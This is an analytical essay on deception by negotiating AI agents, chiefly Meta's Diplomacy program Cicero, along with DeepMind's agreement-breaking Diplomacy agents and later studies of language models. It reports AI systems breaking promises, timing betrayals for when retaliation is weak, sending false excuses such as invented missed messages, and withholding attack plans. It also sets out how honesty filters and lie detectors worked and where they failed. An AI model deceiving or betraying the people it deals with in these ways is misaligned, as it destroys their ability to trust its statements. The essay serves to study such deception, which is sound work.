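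There is also a more innocent explanation of the feigned interest. A bargainer who opens by asking for nearly everything will, without any pretence, ask for some worthless items and give those up first, because losing them doesn't lower its score. Under the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, the bot intended to deceive only if it asked for the books because of how the partner would respond. One could test this by fixing the partner's replies and checking whether the bot still asked. Lewis and colleagues did not run this test, although the rollouts would have made it easy by calculating an expected score for every candidate message.

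Later language models give some evidence about the effect of imitation without training to win points. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had models play the same item-splitting game and measured how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two versions of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text scored 0.33 and 0.31. Telling models to maximise their points lowered the scores on this measure in this game. Most models played the game badly, so some of the false beliefs may have come from confusion.

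Changing the training objective had a clearer effect in another task that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, where a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. They trained the smaller Llama model with a penalty for misleading the buyer. It scored 0.11 for deception, compared with 0.49 for the version that Llama's developer had trained to follow instructions. Its average task success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

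### Diplomacy programs that make agreements

In DeepMind's study, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), players made explicit agreements that they could break. The researchers started with programs that played Diplomacy without talking and had learned first from human games, then by reinforcement learning. One neural network proposed moves, and another estimated each player's chance of winning. The researchers then let the programs make agreements about the coming turn, using fixed signals instead of English.

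The experiments used two sets of negotiation rules. Under the simpler set, two players could agree only to peace, which meant neither would attack the other's territory or help anyone else do so. Peace took effect if both proposed it. Under the other set, each player could send every other player one plan listing all the orders the two of them would give. Each player then chose one plan from those it had sent or received, and two players had an agreement only if they chose the same plan.

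To judge a plan, a program simulated the next turn many times with and without it. It looked for the plan that maximised

(*d*₁ − *d*₁⁰)(*d*₂ − *d*₂⁰),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two players' chances of winning under the plan, and *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ are their chances without it. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer in game theory to the question of what deal two parties should reach. Suppose that both players have a 10% chance without a deal. A plan that gives them 18% and 11% scores 8 × 1 = 8, while one that gives them 14% and 13% scores 4 × 3 = 12. The program prefers the second plan because it is more balanced, and the other player is therefore more likely to accept it.

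In the first experiments, the programs always kept their agreements. Those that could agree on complete plans won up to 2.49 times as often as programs that could not communicate, and those that could agree only on peace won up to 56% more often.

### Removing the obligation

Kramár and colleagues then added players that negotiated exactly as the honest ones did but could break their agreements. The Simple Deviator chose its orders as though no agreement existed. The Conditional Deviator assumed that its partner would keep the agreement, simulated both keeping and breaking it, and chose whichever gave it the better chance of winning. The Simple Deviator clearly beat the honest negotiators, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as they did.

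People wrote the rule that let these programs deviate, so the broken agreements are not evidence that deception arises unprompted. But the rule is simple. An honest negotiator in this system also picks the move with the best estimated outcome, with an added restriction that limits it to moves its agreement allows. Without that restriction, the same calculation leads it to break the agreement. Cicero's planner, too, chooses its final orders after negotiations end.

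It is harder to say whether the Conditional Deviator's promises were premeditated deception. When it accepts an agreement, it has not yet computed whether it would gain by breaking it, so it has no plan to betray that particular partner. But it follows a fixed rule of breaking any agreement when it would gain by doing so, and a person who made promises on that basis would not be sincere.

### Why a program breaks its word, and what stops it

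Suppose an agent and its ally are neighbours in Diplomacy, and they consider leaving their shared border undefended so that both can fight elsewhere. The invented numbers below give each player's chance of winning, in per cent.

| What happens | Agent | Ally |
|---|---|---|
| The ally refuses and guards the border | 14 | 14 |
| The ally agrees and the agent keeps its word | 20 | 20 |
| The ally agrees and the agent attacks | 28 | 8 |
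| The ally agrees, the agent attacks and the ally retaliates | 16 | 6 |

Without retaliation, an agent that chooses its best move after agreeing will attack its ally, because attacking gives it a 28% chance of winning and keeping the agreement gives it 20%. An ally who foresees this will refuse the agreement, because refusing gives it a 14% chance and being attacked gives it 8%. Both then have a 14% chance, although both could have had 20% by keeping the agreement.

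If the ally is certain to retaliate, attacking gives the agent 16 and keeping its word gives it 20, so it keeps its word. The ally can safely agree. In general, the agent breaks an agreement when

*g* > *q* × *c*,

where *g* is what it gains by attacking (8 here), *c* is what retaliation would cost it (12), and *q* is the probability that the ally retaliates. In this example, the ally must retaliate more than two times in three to deter the attack. Rules that reward cooperation work on the other side of the comparison, by reducing *g*.

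Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, use similar comparisons to detect lies by human Diplomacy players. They calculate three quantities for each proposal, using the part of Cicero that estimates players' prospects:

- The *bait* is what the victim would gain by going along with the proposal if the promise were true. In the example, it is 20 − 14 = 6.
- The *switch* is what the victim loses if the promise turns out to be false, which is 20 − 8 = 12.
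- The *edge* is what the deceiver gains because the victim went along, which is 28 − 14 = 14.

A program that combined these numbers with the message's text was right 95% of the time when it flagged a lie. Lies are rare among people too. In twelve games, players marked 842 of their own 17,289 messages as lies, or about 5%.

### Punishing players who break agreements

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of player that respond to a broken agreement. The Binary Negotiator makes no more agreements with the offender for the rest of the game. The Sanctioning Agent chooses the moves that maximise its own chance of winning minus the offender's. In one example, retaliating against an ally's attack would reduce a player's chance of winning from 8% to 6% and the attacker's from 28% to 16%. A player that cared only about its own chances would not retaliate, but a Sanctioning Agent would, because it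 would score 6 − 16 = −10 for retaliating and 8 − 28 = −20 for doing nothing.

Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the Conditional Deviator's advantage and in some line-ups won more often than it did. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, they won much more often than the deviators did. Neither kind of punisher did worse for its strategy when playing with honest partners, because both behaved like honest negotiators until somebody broke an agreement.

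The Conditional Deviator was easy to punish because it broke agreements for even a tiny gain and so made enemies early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate was below another. It measured that ability as the smaller of two figures, the chances of its strongest partner and the combined chances of all the remaining players, because a weak partner cannot do much harm and a dominant one probably has reason to attack anyway.

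They tried many pairs of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games with each, and kept the pair that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents. The results for the best pair were:

| | Peace agreements | Complete plans |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it first broke one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games in which it did | 101 turns | 110 turns |
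| How often it won those games | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won overall than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The Learned Deviator kept its word for most of the game and broke it near the end, when retaliation could do little. In the example, if the ally had become so weak that retaliation took only 5 points from the agent, attacking would give it 23 points and keeping its word 20. The 1.0% and 1.7% advantages show how much betrayal helped better than the agent's win rate in games where it broke an agreement. That rate was above half, but the agent had waited for favourable positions before breaking its word. The high share of agreements it kept could also mislead a partner, since a long record of honesty gave no assurance about the last few turns.

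Human players sometimes follow the same strategy, and Kramár and colleagues think this may be because the game rewards it. Their experiment supports this, because they chose the thresholds only by the number of wins. However, the underlying networks had first learned from human games, so human habits could still have had some influence.

### The cost of punishing

Punishment did not make honesty completely stable. In the example, the ally loses 2 points by retaliating, so a player that learns to improve its own results might stop retaliating. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium, since its members could gain a little by breaking agreements or by no longer punishing others. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) warn that such incentives could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest having the same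 players meet over many games or keeping a record of their reputations.

Language models do not reliably sustain cooperation by punishing one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in a game in which the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player is tempted to let the others do it. Players could spend their own resources to punish or reward one another. Models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation, while ordinary language models did better.

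*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) found that language models also broke agreements when they negotiated and then carried out unenforced catering contracts. It compared the models with three idealised players that closely resemble DeepMind's: one that always complies, one that exploits a complier, and one that complies until the other side breaks the contract. Against cooperative partners, the language models broke their contracts in 16% to 90% of runs, although they had no programmed rule for when to deviate. They did so just as readily when the contracts were easy to fulfil. Telling them not to, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, lowered the range to 2.8% to 13.1%, but their profits fell substantially.

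## How Cicero planned, spoke and was meant to stay honest

Cicero had to plan moves and negotiate in English. DeepMind's earlier Diplomacy programs could plan around agreements but negotiated only with fixed signals, while Facebook's haggling bots wrote English but had little to plan. Cicero's developers at Meta used a planner to choose moves and a separate language model to write messages that suited them. The language model "is not responsible for the plans", Noam Brown, by then at Meta, explained in Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*. Cicero's honesty therefore depended on how closely its messages followed its plan, and on whether it kept to that plan until orders were due.

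### Why self-play was not enough

Pluribus and DeepNash learned without human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried the same approach on a version of Diplomacy without messages. Their program, DORA, started from random play and beat leading human players at a two-player variant, averaging 78% of the points after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, by contrast, each agent scored below average against six copies of another. When a game ends without an outright winner, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so seven equal players average 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that relied on human games, scored 11%, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Two DORAs trained from different random starting points each scored less than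 8% against six copies of the other.

Allies in Diplomacy have to agree on details. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. If France and Germany want to take Belgium together, France can move in with German support, or Germany with French support. Either plan works, but only if both players expect the same one. Self-play settles on one set of conventions, which may not be the one humans use. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in a game with free conversation, a program trained this way would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

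In a tournament of 200 games without messages, each with one program and six people, DORA averaged a score of 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Diplodocus-High, which also learned by self-play but with a penalty for straying from human play, averaged 27% and ranked first.

Copying human play is not enough either. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested programs in a mixed pool of eight. A model trained only to predict human orders averaged 7.9%, while a program that used the same model to guide its planning averaged 32.9%.

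A model that only imitates human players is also easy to fool. In one position, Cicero's imitation model gave a 94% probability that England would land an army in Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to land in Belgium instead, though England had never agreed to this, the model gave Belgium an 85% probability. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect the model had learned to treat such thanks as proof of an agreement because, in human games, they nearly always follow a real one.

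### Planning close to human play

Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL, models each player as pursuing a high score while playing roughly as people do. For a strategy π, the player maximises

*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ).

Here *u*(π) is the expected score and τ is the anchor policy, the imitation model's prediction of what this player will do. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ:

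*D*(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)).

The number λ sets the size of piKL's penalty for departing from its reference policy. DeepNash penalized its players in the same way, but it kept updating the reference, whereas piKL's stays fixed at human play.

In each round, the algorithm gives every action a probability proportional to τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's average value against the other players' choices so far. Its prediction is the average of these probabilities over all rounds.

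Suppose a player has promised to leave a border alone. The imitation model gives a 90% chance that the player keeps the promise and 10% that they attack, and attacking would raise their expected score by 0.02. The prediction then depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Predicted chance of attack |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 11% |

In each round, Cicero drew λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, in effect assuming that an opponent could be anyone from a player who does whatever benefits them most to one who mostly follows custom. Together, the six values give about a 47% chance of an attack in the example. Cicero predicted another player's orders by weighing what that player had said against what they stood to gain by doing otherwise. It had no separate test for whether a message was a lie.

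The estimates of expected score came from self-play, in which copies of the program played one another while being kept close to human play. A neural network learned to predict each player's final score from the board and recent orders. Its input did not include messages, because simulating conversations throughout training would have taken too much computation. When the developers replaced it with a network trained only on human games, Cicero's average score against six imitation programs fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

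### One turn through the system

During each negotiation period, Cicero went through the following steps:

1. A model trained on human games reads the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations, and predicts every player's orders. These predictions are the anchor policies. Cicero keeps the 35 most plausible sets of orders for each player.
2. The planner runs piKL for Cicero and one other player at a time, for 256 rounds, while a policy learned in self-play fills in the other five. It works in pairs because conversations are private. If Cicero, as Italy, has agreed something with Austria, its prediction for France must not assume that France knows.
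3. The planner samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and chooses the orders for Cicero that do best against them, with a small bonus for orders that fit the conversation.
4. For each player Cicero might write to, it selects orders that it would like that player to give.
5. The language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, writes messages that fit both sets of orders. Together these two sets are the intent.
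6. Filters discard bad messages. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from deliberately corrupted ones, rejected 53% of what the language model wrote in league games.
7. After every message sent or received, the planning starts again. When time runs out, Cicero submits its most recent plan.

Pluribus computed a strategy for every hand it might hold and then chose an action at random. Cicero's planner instead produces a single set of orders, because a random choice made after its conversations could contradict what Cicero had said.

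The orders in step 4 must be plausible, meaning at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely orders, according to both piKL and a model of what people in that position talk about. Cicero picks whichever qualifying orders are best for itself. Suppose it plans to enter Belgium, and Germany has a 50% chance of holding its position, a 20% chance of supporting the move and a 3% chance of abandoning Holland. Abandoning Holland would suit Cicero best but falls below the 5% cut-off, so Cicero asks for support.

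Bakhtin and colleagues show how England's replies change Cicero's predictions and moves in a position where Cicero, playing France, is fighting England at sea and offers a truce. If England agrees to leave the Channel, the planner predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw. Cicero then pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies off the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, the planner predicts an attack, and Cicero attacks too. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero leaves Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

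### Matching the words to the plan

The developers tried to keep Cicero honest mainly by basing each message on the orders it was planning to submit at that moment. They could instead have let the planner choose other orders to talk about, such as the ones it would be most useful for the recipient to believe. They write that their choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty" and its ability to coordinate, but risks telling an opponent where Cicero will attack. It also required the language model to write messages of a kind that was rare in its training data, since people seldom tell their victims about planned attacks.

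Two expert players on the team rated unfiltered messages for 126 positions. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a model given the board but not the plan.

Cicero's language model had to learn what an honest statement of a plan looks like, which was difficult because the human messages in its training data came with no record of what their writers intended. Labelling each message with the orders the writer eventually gave would have taught the model to lie. Suppose a German player promises England to move to Sweden and then attacks Norway. From many such pairs, the model would learn to promise a move to Sweden whenever the planner chose to attack Norway.

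Cicero's developers trained a separate intent model to infer the orders behind a message, and tried to keep lies out of its training data. For each turn in the human games, they calculated how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", given the conversation and the orders that followed. The turn's lie score was the highest of these probabilities for any pair of players, and they removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

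The intent model then labelled every message in the human games. So that its labels would assume each message was sincere, the developers cut the conversation off after that message and added two invented ones in which both players confirm that they have entered the orders. On 194 hand-labelled messages, the inferred orders included the right ones 97% of the time. The figure was 93% when suspicious turns were left in, and 77% without any of the refinements.

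So the lies stayed in the language model's training data, but with different labels. A false promise to go to Sweden was now labelled "going to Sweden", and the model learned to associate the promise with that plan. The lie score has a weakness because it finds lies by the complaints they provoke. Someone who never discovers a lie has no reason to complain, and a false rumour about a third player may not show up in anybody's orders.

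The last check came after Cicero had written a message. A model estimated the probability of Cicero's planned orders twice, first from the conversation so far and then with the new message added. If the message lowered the probability by more than 0.005, the filter rejected it. For example, announcing a move to Sweden makes an attack on Norway look less likely, so the filter should block that announcement if Cicero is planning the attack.

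The developers calibrated this intent-correspondence filter on 1,013 messages from five games. Annotators had marked 20 of these as contradicting the plan. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) and rejected 24% of the others. About 760 messages would have passed, including seven contradictory ones, which cut the share of contradictions from 2% to a little under 1%. With only 20 examples, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 40% and 85%. In league games, the filter rejected 19% of the messages the language model produced.

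The team kept Cicero honest partly to help it win. Brown told Popular Science that early versions were more openly deceptive and did quite poorly, and that Cicero did much better once the team added filters against lying. The published simulations can't confirm this. One Cicero playing against six imitation programs scored 32.0%, and removing the intents and all the filters raised its score to 35.5%. But the unfiltered version sent more messages, and the imitation programs tend to play in a friendly way towards players that message them a lot. The same change made no measurable difference when Cicero played against six other Ciceros.

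### Where deception could still enter

An intent covered the current turn and the next one or so, but the planner only worked on the current turn. To save time, the developers filled in the later orders with a model that imitates what people in that position would intend. A message offering Italy help next year therefore reflected what a human player might have planned, and when that year came, the planner started afresh. Cicero had no plan either to keep or to break such an offer, so the offer was not premeditated deception.

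Promises about the current turn could also become outdated when Cicero changed its plan. It might tell England that its fleet would withdraw because the planner had chosen that order, and then get a message from Germany that led the planner to choose another. The model that decided whether to write to each player used the conversation and the board but not Cicero's intents, so a change of plan did not in itself prompt a message to the player relying on the old one. In the league, where turns lasted five minutes, a separate machine handled each conversation to save time, and a message from Germany did not interrupt one on its way to England. Cicero could therefore send a promise that was already slightly out of date.

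Another filter made Cicero less open. In sensitive situations, Cicero generated eight candidate messages, predicted how the recipient would respond to each, and calculated the expected score of its planned orders against that response. If the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.007 points, or by a factor of 1.1, it discarded the worst three and sent one of the others at random. The developers set these thresholds so the filter would apply about 15% of the time.

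The purpose was to stop Cicero from giving away its attacks. A message that warned the victim would lead them to defend, lower Cicero's expected score and probably end up among the bottom three. A message that denied the attack should fail the correspondence filter. The remaining messages are vague or change the subject. By Sobel's measure, such a message is deceptive whenever the program also wrote a franker one and discarded it. Brown acknowledged to Popular Science that the bot would "strategically leave out information", such as the parts of a plan that involve attacking the person it is talking to.

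Step 4 allows something similar. If Cicero plans to attack Germany, it will often benefit most from German orders that send Germany's armies elsewhere. Cicero can then encourage Germany to march east without saying anything false about its own moves. The correspondence filter checks only whether a message makes Cicero's own orders seem less likely, so it may well let such a message through.

Finally, an intent consists only of orders, so it doesn't include how Cicero regards an ally or what other players have told it. Bakhtin and colleagues give sample messages for a plan in which Cicero, playing England, lands an army in Belgium with French and German help. Cicero asks both countries for support, but it also tells Germany that France will fall now that Italy is attacking. Both messages fit the plan, though France would have wanted to know what Cicero told Germany.

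### What a promise was worth

The final orders came from a single rule. Cicero chose the action *a* that maximised

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 log τ(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is its expected score against the predicted orders of the others, and τ(*a*) is the probability that the imitation model gives to the action after reading the conversation. Because a promise makes the promised move more probable, the second term rewards keeping one's word.

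The reward is small. If the imitation model gives 0.9 to keeping a promise and 0.1 to breaking it, breaking it wins when the gain in expected score exceeds

0.003 × (log 0.9 − log 0.1) = 0.003 × log 9 ≈ 0.0066.

The average score is 1/7, or about 0.143, so a gain of about 0.007 is enough. Greater certainty that a person would keep the promise raises the bar only slowly:

| Anchor probability of keeping the promise | Anchor probability of breaking it | Gain needed to break it |
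|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.021 |

Suppose that six players finish with five supply centres and one with four. A player with five scores 25/166, or 0.151. If that player had taken one centre from another player with five, the score would be 36/168, or 0.214. An attack that raised the chance of finishing with that extra centre by about ten percentage points would therefore justify breaking the promise in the first example.

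Bakhtin and colleagues say that the term made Cicero prefer consistency with the conversation when several actions had similar values, which roughly fits these numbers. They also multiplied λ by ten on the first turn to make openings more varied and human. If this rule also used the larger λ, a promise about the opening move was worth about 0.066, nearly half an average score.

Cicero predicted that other players would be more faithful to the conversation than it was. Four of the six values of λ it used for them were at least three times as large as its own 0.003. The developers gave Cicero a low λ so that it could depart from the typical human move when that move was a mistake, but this also let it depart when the typical move was to keep a promise.

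Nothing else in the rule penalised betrayal itself. In the earlier border example, an agent keeps its word if the ally is likely enough to retaliate. Cicero's value network could reflect the usual consequences of attacking a neighbour, because its input included the board and recent orders. But its input did not include messages, so an attack that broke a promise had the same value as an identical attack on someone to whom Cicero had promised nothing. The developers say that Cicero did not model how its dialogue would affect its relationships over the course of a game. The victim's anger would show up in the next turn's conversation, and Cicero would plan around it only then, after the attack.

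Human data also contributed to this. The anchor in the final rule predicts what people do after a given conversation, and people sometimes break their promises. The developers describe removing suspicious turns only from the intent model's training data, so the anchor model probably learned from betrayals as well as kept promises. The term meant to favour consistency would therefore favour betrayal where people in Cicero's position would usually betray an ally.

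### Forty games in an online league

Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Games took up to two hours and ended after the game year 1908. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It came second among the 19 participants who played five or more games, and first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants held within the league. It sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play.

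The site tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told the players that one of their opponents was a program. One player said after a game that an account might be a bot, and the others seem not to have noticed. This matters for the result because, in earlier games without messages, players who knew a bot was present had tried to identify it and gang up on it.

Cicero's conversations helped it work with other players. In a coordinated support move, one player backs a move that another actually makes. Cicero's final orders produced an average of 2.6 of these per game. The orders it had planned at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken, would have produced 2.1. Human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

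Wongkamjan and colleagues later tested Cicero against people who knew they were playing a bot. Cicero won 20 of 24 games, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. They had earlier run 180 games with Cicero in every seat, allowing three of the seven copies to communicate. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The most useful kind of communication, messages restricted to game actions, added 0.2, with a margin of error that included zero. Most of Cicero's strength seems to have come from its planner, and its messages, honest or not, had little detectable effect in these games.

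## What Cicero told other players, and how often it broke its word

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in their paper that they had made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a team member who had also led the work on Facebook's haggling bots, went further on Twitter in 2022, writing that they had designed Cicero to "never intentionally backstab". His reason was that its messages matched its plans when it sent them, though it sometimes changed those plans later.

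Park and colleagues read transcripts of Cicero's games and found "numerous examples of deception" that Meta had not reported. They accuse Cicero of premeditated deception, breaking its agreements and telling outright lies. When the journal *Patterns* published their survey in May 2024, Meta gave the news agency AFP a statement that did not address the transcripts. The company said that Cicero was purely a research project whose models could only play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the work in its products.

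A few transcripts cannot refute "largely honest", because it is a claim about frequency. Lewis's claim covers every message, and Meta's own figures count against it. In the team's calibration test, just under 1% of the messages that passed the filter for contradictions still contradicted Cicero's plan. At that rate, about 50 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league would have been false when it sent them. The test was small and used an early version of Cicero, so the true number could be quite different. But Bakhtin and colleagues concede that Cicero occasionally contradicted its plans.

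### France, Germany and England

Park and colleagues' main example of premeditated deception comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero discussed with Germany which of them should move into the North Sea against England. It then promised England support if anyone invaded the North Sea. After that, it told Germany to go ahead and said that England believed it had French support. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot have changed its mind, because it planned the attack with Germany before it made the promise to England.

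The order of the messages is good evidence that Cicero's promise to England was false when it was sent, but it isn't proof. Cicero recomputed its orders after every message it sent or received, so it could have planned an attack while writing to Germany, switched to supporting England while writing to England, and then switched back. Each message would then have been sincere when Cicero sent it. But this requires two reversals, one just before the promise and one just after it. It is simpler to suppose that Cicero was planning to help Germany throughout.

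Cicero's design made such a message possible. It learned from the messages of people who had seldom been honest with someone they were about to attack, and its filter for contradictions missed about a third of them in calibration. The value filter may have made such messages more likely, since it tended to discard frank warnings.

The broken promise may also have been accidental. Cicero's messages in the league could be slightly out of date, so the promise could have come from a plan it had just dropped.

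We can't tell from Cicero's remark to Germany about what England believed whether the planner was counting on England to be fooled, even though the remark sounds like an admission. The language model that wrote it received Cicero's conversations with all six other players as input, including the promise to England. It had also learned from people who said this sort of thing to their accomplices.

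Cicero's planned orders when it wrote to England would settle the question. Park and colleagues print the messages but not the orders, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not discuss the game. Meta published Cicero's code, so a researcher could give the program the same position and conversation and see what it plans. The planner samples at random, so this would show how likely each plan was, but not which one Cicero had.

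In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of an area between them, and soon afterwards proposed a joint attack on England to Germany. Replanning is enough to explain this reversal, since promises had little effect on Cicero's final choice of orders.

Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues attribute the win to its repeated deception, but Cicero's planner was strong enough to win many games without deception. They write that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies", but they don't count how often it kept its agreements.

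### The broken agreement with Russia

In another game, Cicero played Austria and agreed with the human playing Russia that neither would attack the other, but then attacked. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that, to be honest, it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria.

Replanning is enough to explain the attack, as it is for the one on England. A pact like this covers many turns, but Cicero's planner worked only on the current one.

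Park and colleagues present Cicero's answer as its explanation of the deception, but the language model that wrote the answer received only the planner's orders, not the reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this limited Cicero's ability to explain its actions. They noticed that the model was bad at justifying complicated plans. To catch its worst attempts, they had a weaker model finish sentences such as "I moved to the English Channel because..." and trained a classifier to tell the results from human explanations.

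So Cicero's answer to Russia was probably just the kind of thing a player says after a betrayal, but it could still have been true. The planner predicted every player's orders. If it gave a high probability to a Russian attack, striking first was sensible. If it expected Russia to keep the peace, Cicero had made up a motive. We can't tell which from the transcript, but we could from the planner's prediction for Russia.

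### A girlfriend and a missed message

Cicero once went offline for ten minutes in the middle of a game because its servers failed. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of its developers, made the exchange public in 2022.

This was imitated small talk. The language model had learned from people who chatted about their lives between moves, and it had no information about the outage. In the supplement to their paper, the developers report that the model tended to invent details about its personal life, earlier games and trouble with the website. They blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", which they had collected from games Cicero played against itself. The list stopped 10 messages in a sample of 1,330 unfiltered ones, and it evidently didn't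 cover the message about the girlfriend.

Park and colleagues call the reply a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The reply was false, and the player may have believed it, but nothing suggests that Cicero chose it to seem human. The planner chose only orders, and the value filter scored messages by how they would change the recipient's next moves, which a phone call would hardly do. The more important false belief, that all the opponents were people, came from Meta, which withheld the truth partly to see whether Cicero could pass as human.

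Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player on Cicero's team, describes a second excuse in *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero planned to attack a player or do something else they would resent, it often stopped writing to them. The next turn it would write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra recalls that this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero did not try it repeatedly on the same person. Players often forgave the move as a mistake and kept working with Cicero, which by then had a much better position.

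Unlike the girlfriend story, this excuse contradicted Cicero's own records. Cicero had received the messages and recomputed its plan after each one, so it was telling the player something false about its own conduct, and it had much to gain from the player's forgiveness.

Zijlstra thinks the language model copied the excuse from its training data, where people often give similar excuses after a silence. Some of those excuses were probably false too. In the twelve human games whose players marked their own lies, Wongkamjan and colleagues classified 27 of the 842 lies as false excuses and 24 as withholding information. The largest specific category was lies about moves, with 286.

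The silence before the excuse came from other parts of the system. According to Zijlstra, Cicero's candidate messages were honest about its hostile plans, and the value filter rejected them all. The published filter rejected only three of eight candidates, so either other filters removed the rest or Zijlstra is remembering a different version. The rules for starting conversations may also have contributed. In the first two years of a game, Cicero tried to write to everyone at the start of each turn. After that, it wrote first only to players it planned to cooperate with, so a player it was about to attack would have heard from it less.

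Nobody designed this sequence. Filters and scheduling rules produced the silence, the planner produced the betrayal, and the language model generated the excuse that human players usually give.

### Courting an ally without words

Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for Diplomacy without messages. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home territories, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Austria's, even though the support had no tactical use. Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship, began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

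Diplodocus has no language model, so imitated conversation cannot explain this. But it learned partly from human games, and people who cannot talk also use pointless support orders as a friendly signal. Diplodocus may have made the friendly moves to lower Zijlstra's guard, or it may have made them for other reasons and attacked when an opening appeared. As with the promise to England, the moves alone don't show which explanation is right.

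### Concealment by design

Some writers call Cicero deceptive, whatever its makers wanted, because of its promise to England and its missed-message excuse. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which proposes a way to rate research by the deception involved, bases this conclusion on what a system leads people to believe. It adds that Cicero's makers neither sought nor expected deception.

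That is right about false promises, which the developers worked hard to prevent, but too generous about concealment. Bakhtin and colleagues built the value filter to stop Cicero from revealing its attacks, and they defend it by comparing Diplomacy to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock. They also discuss the danger that programs like Cicero could learn to manipulate people. As described earlier, the model that wrote Cicero's messages learned from lies as well as honest messages, although the same 2026 paper states that the developers excluded deceptive training data, and Park and colleagues make a similar statement.

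### Counting broken commitments

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how common deception was in 24 new games, since transcripts picked for their deceptions can't show this. In each game, two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The players were recruited from Diplomacy forums, paid at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told in advance that some opponents would be programs. They marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and flagged any messages they received that they thought were lies.

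The games produced 27,665 messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a parser to extract the moves mentioned in each message, then checked whether senders made the moves they had promised. They also counted how often one player persuaded another to order a move that the recipient had not planned before the conversation began.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Suggestions that succeeded |
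|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, people broke their word to each other about twice as often as Cicero broke its word to them. But Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, compared with about 107 for a person, and many of the extra messages may not have promised anything. Counted per seat, Cicero broke 1.3 commitments a game and people broke 1.4. The fairest comparison is between Cicero and the people it played, because the first and third rows of the table cover the same pairs of players. Cicero broke 53 commitments to people, and people broke 63 to Cicero, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

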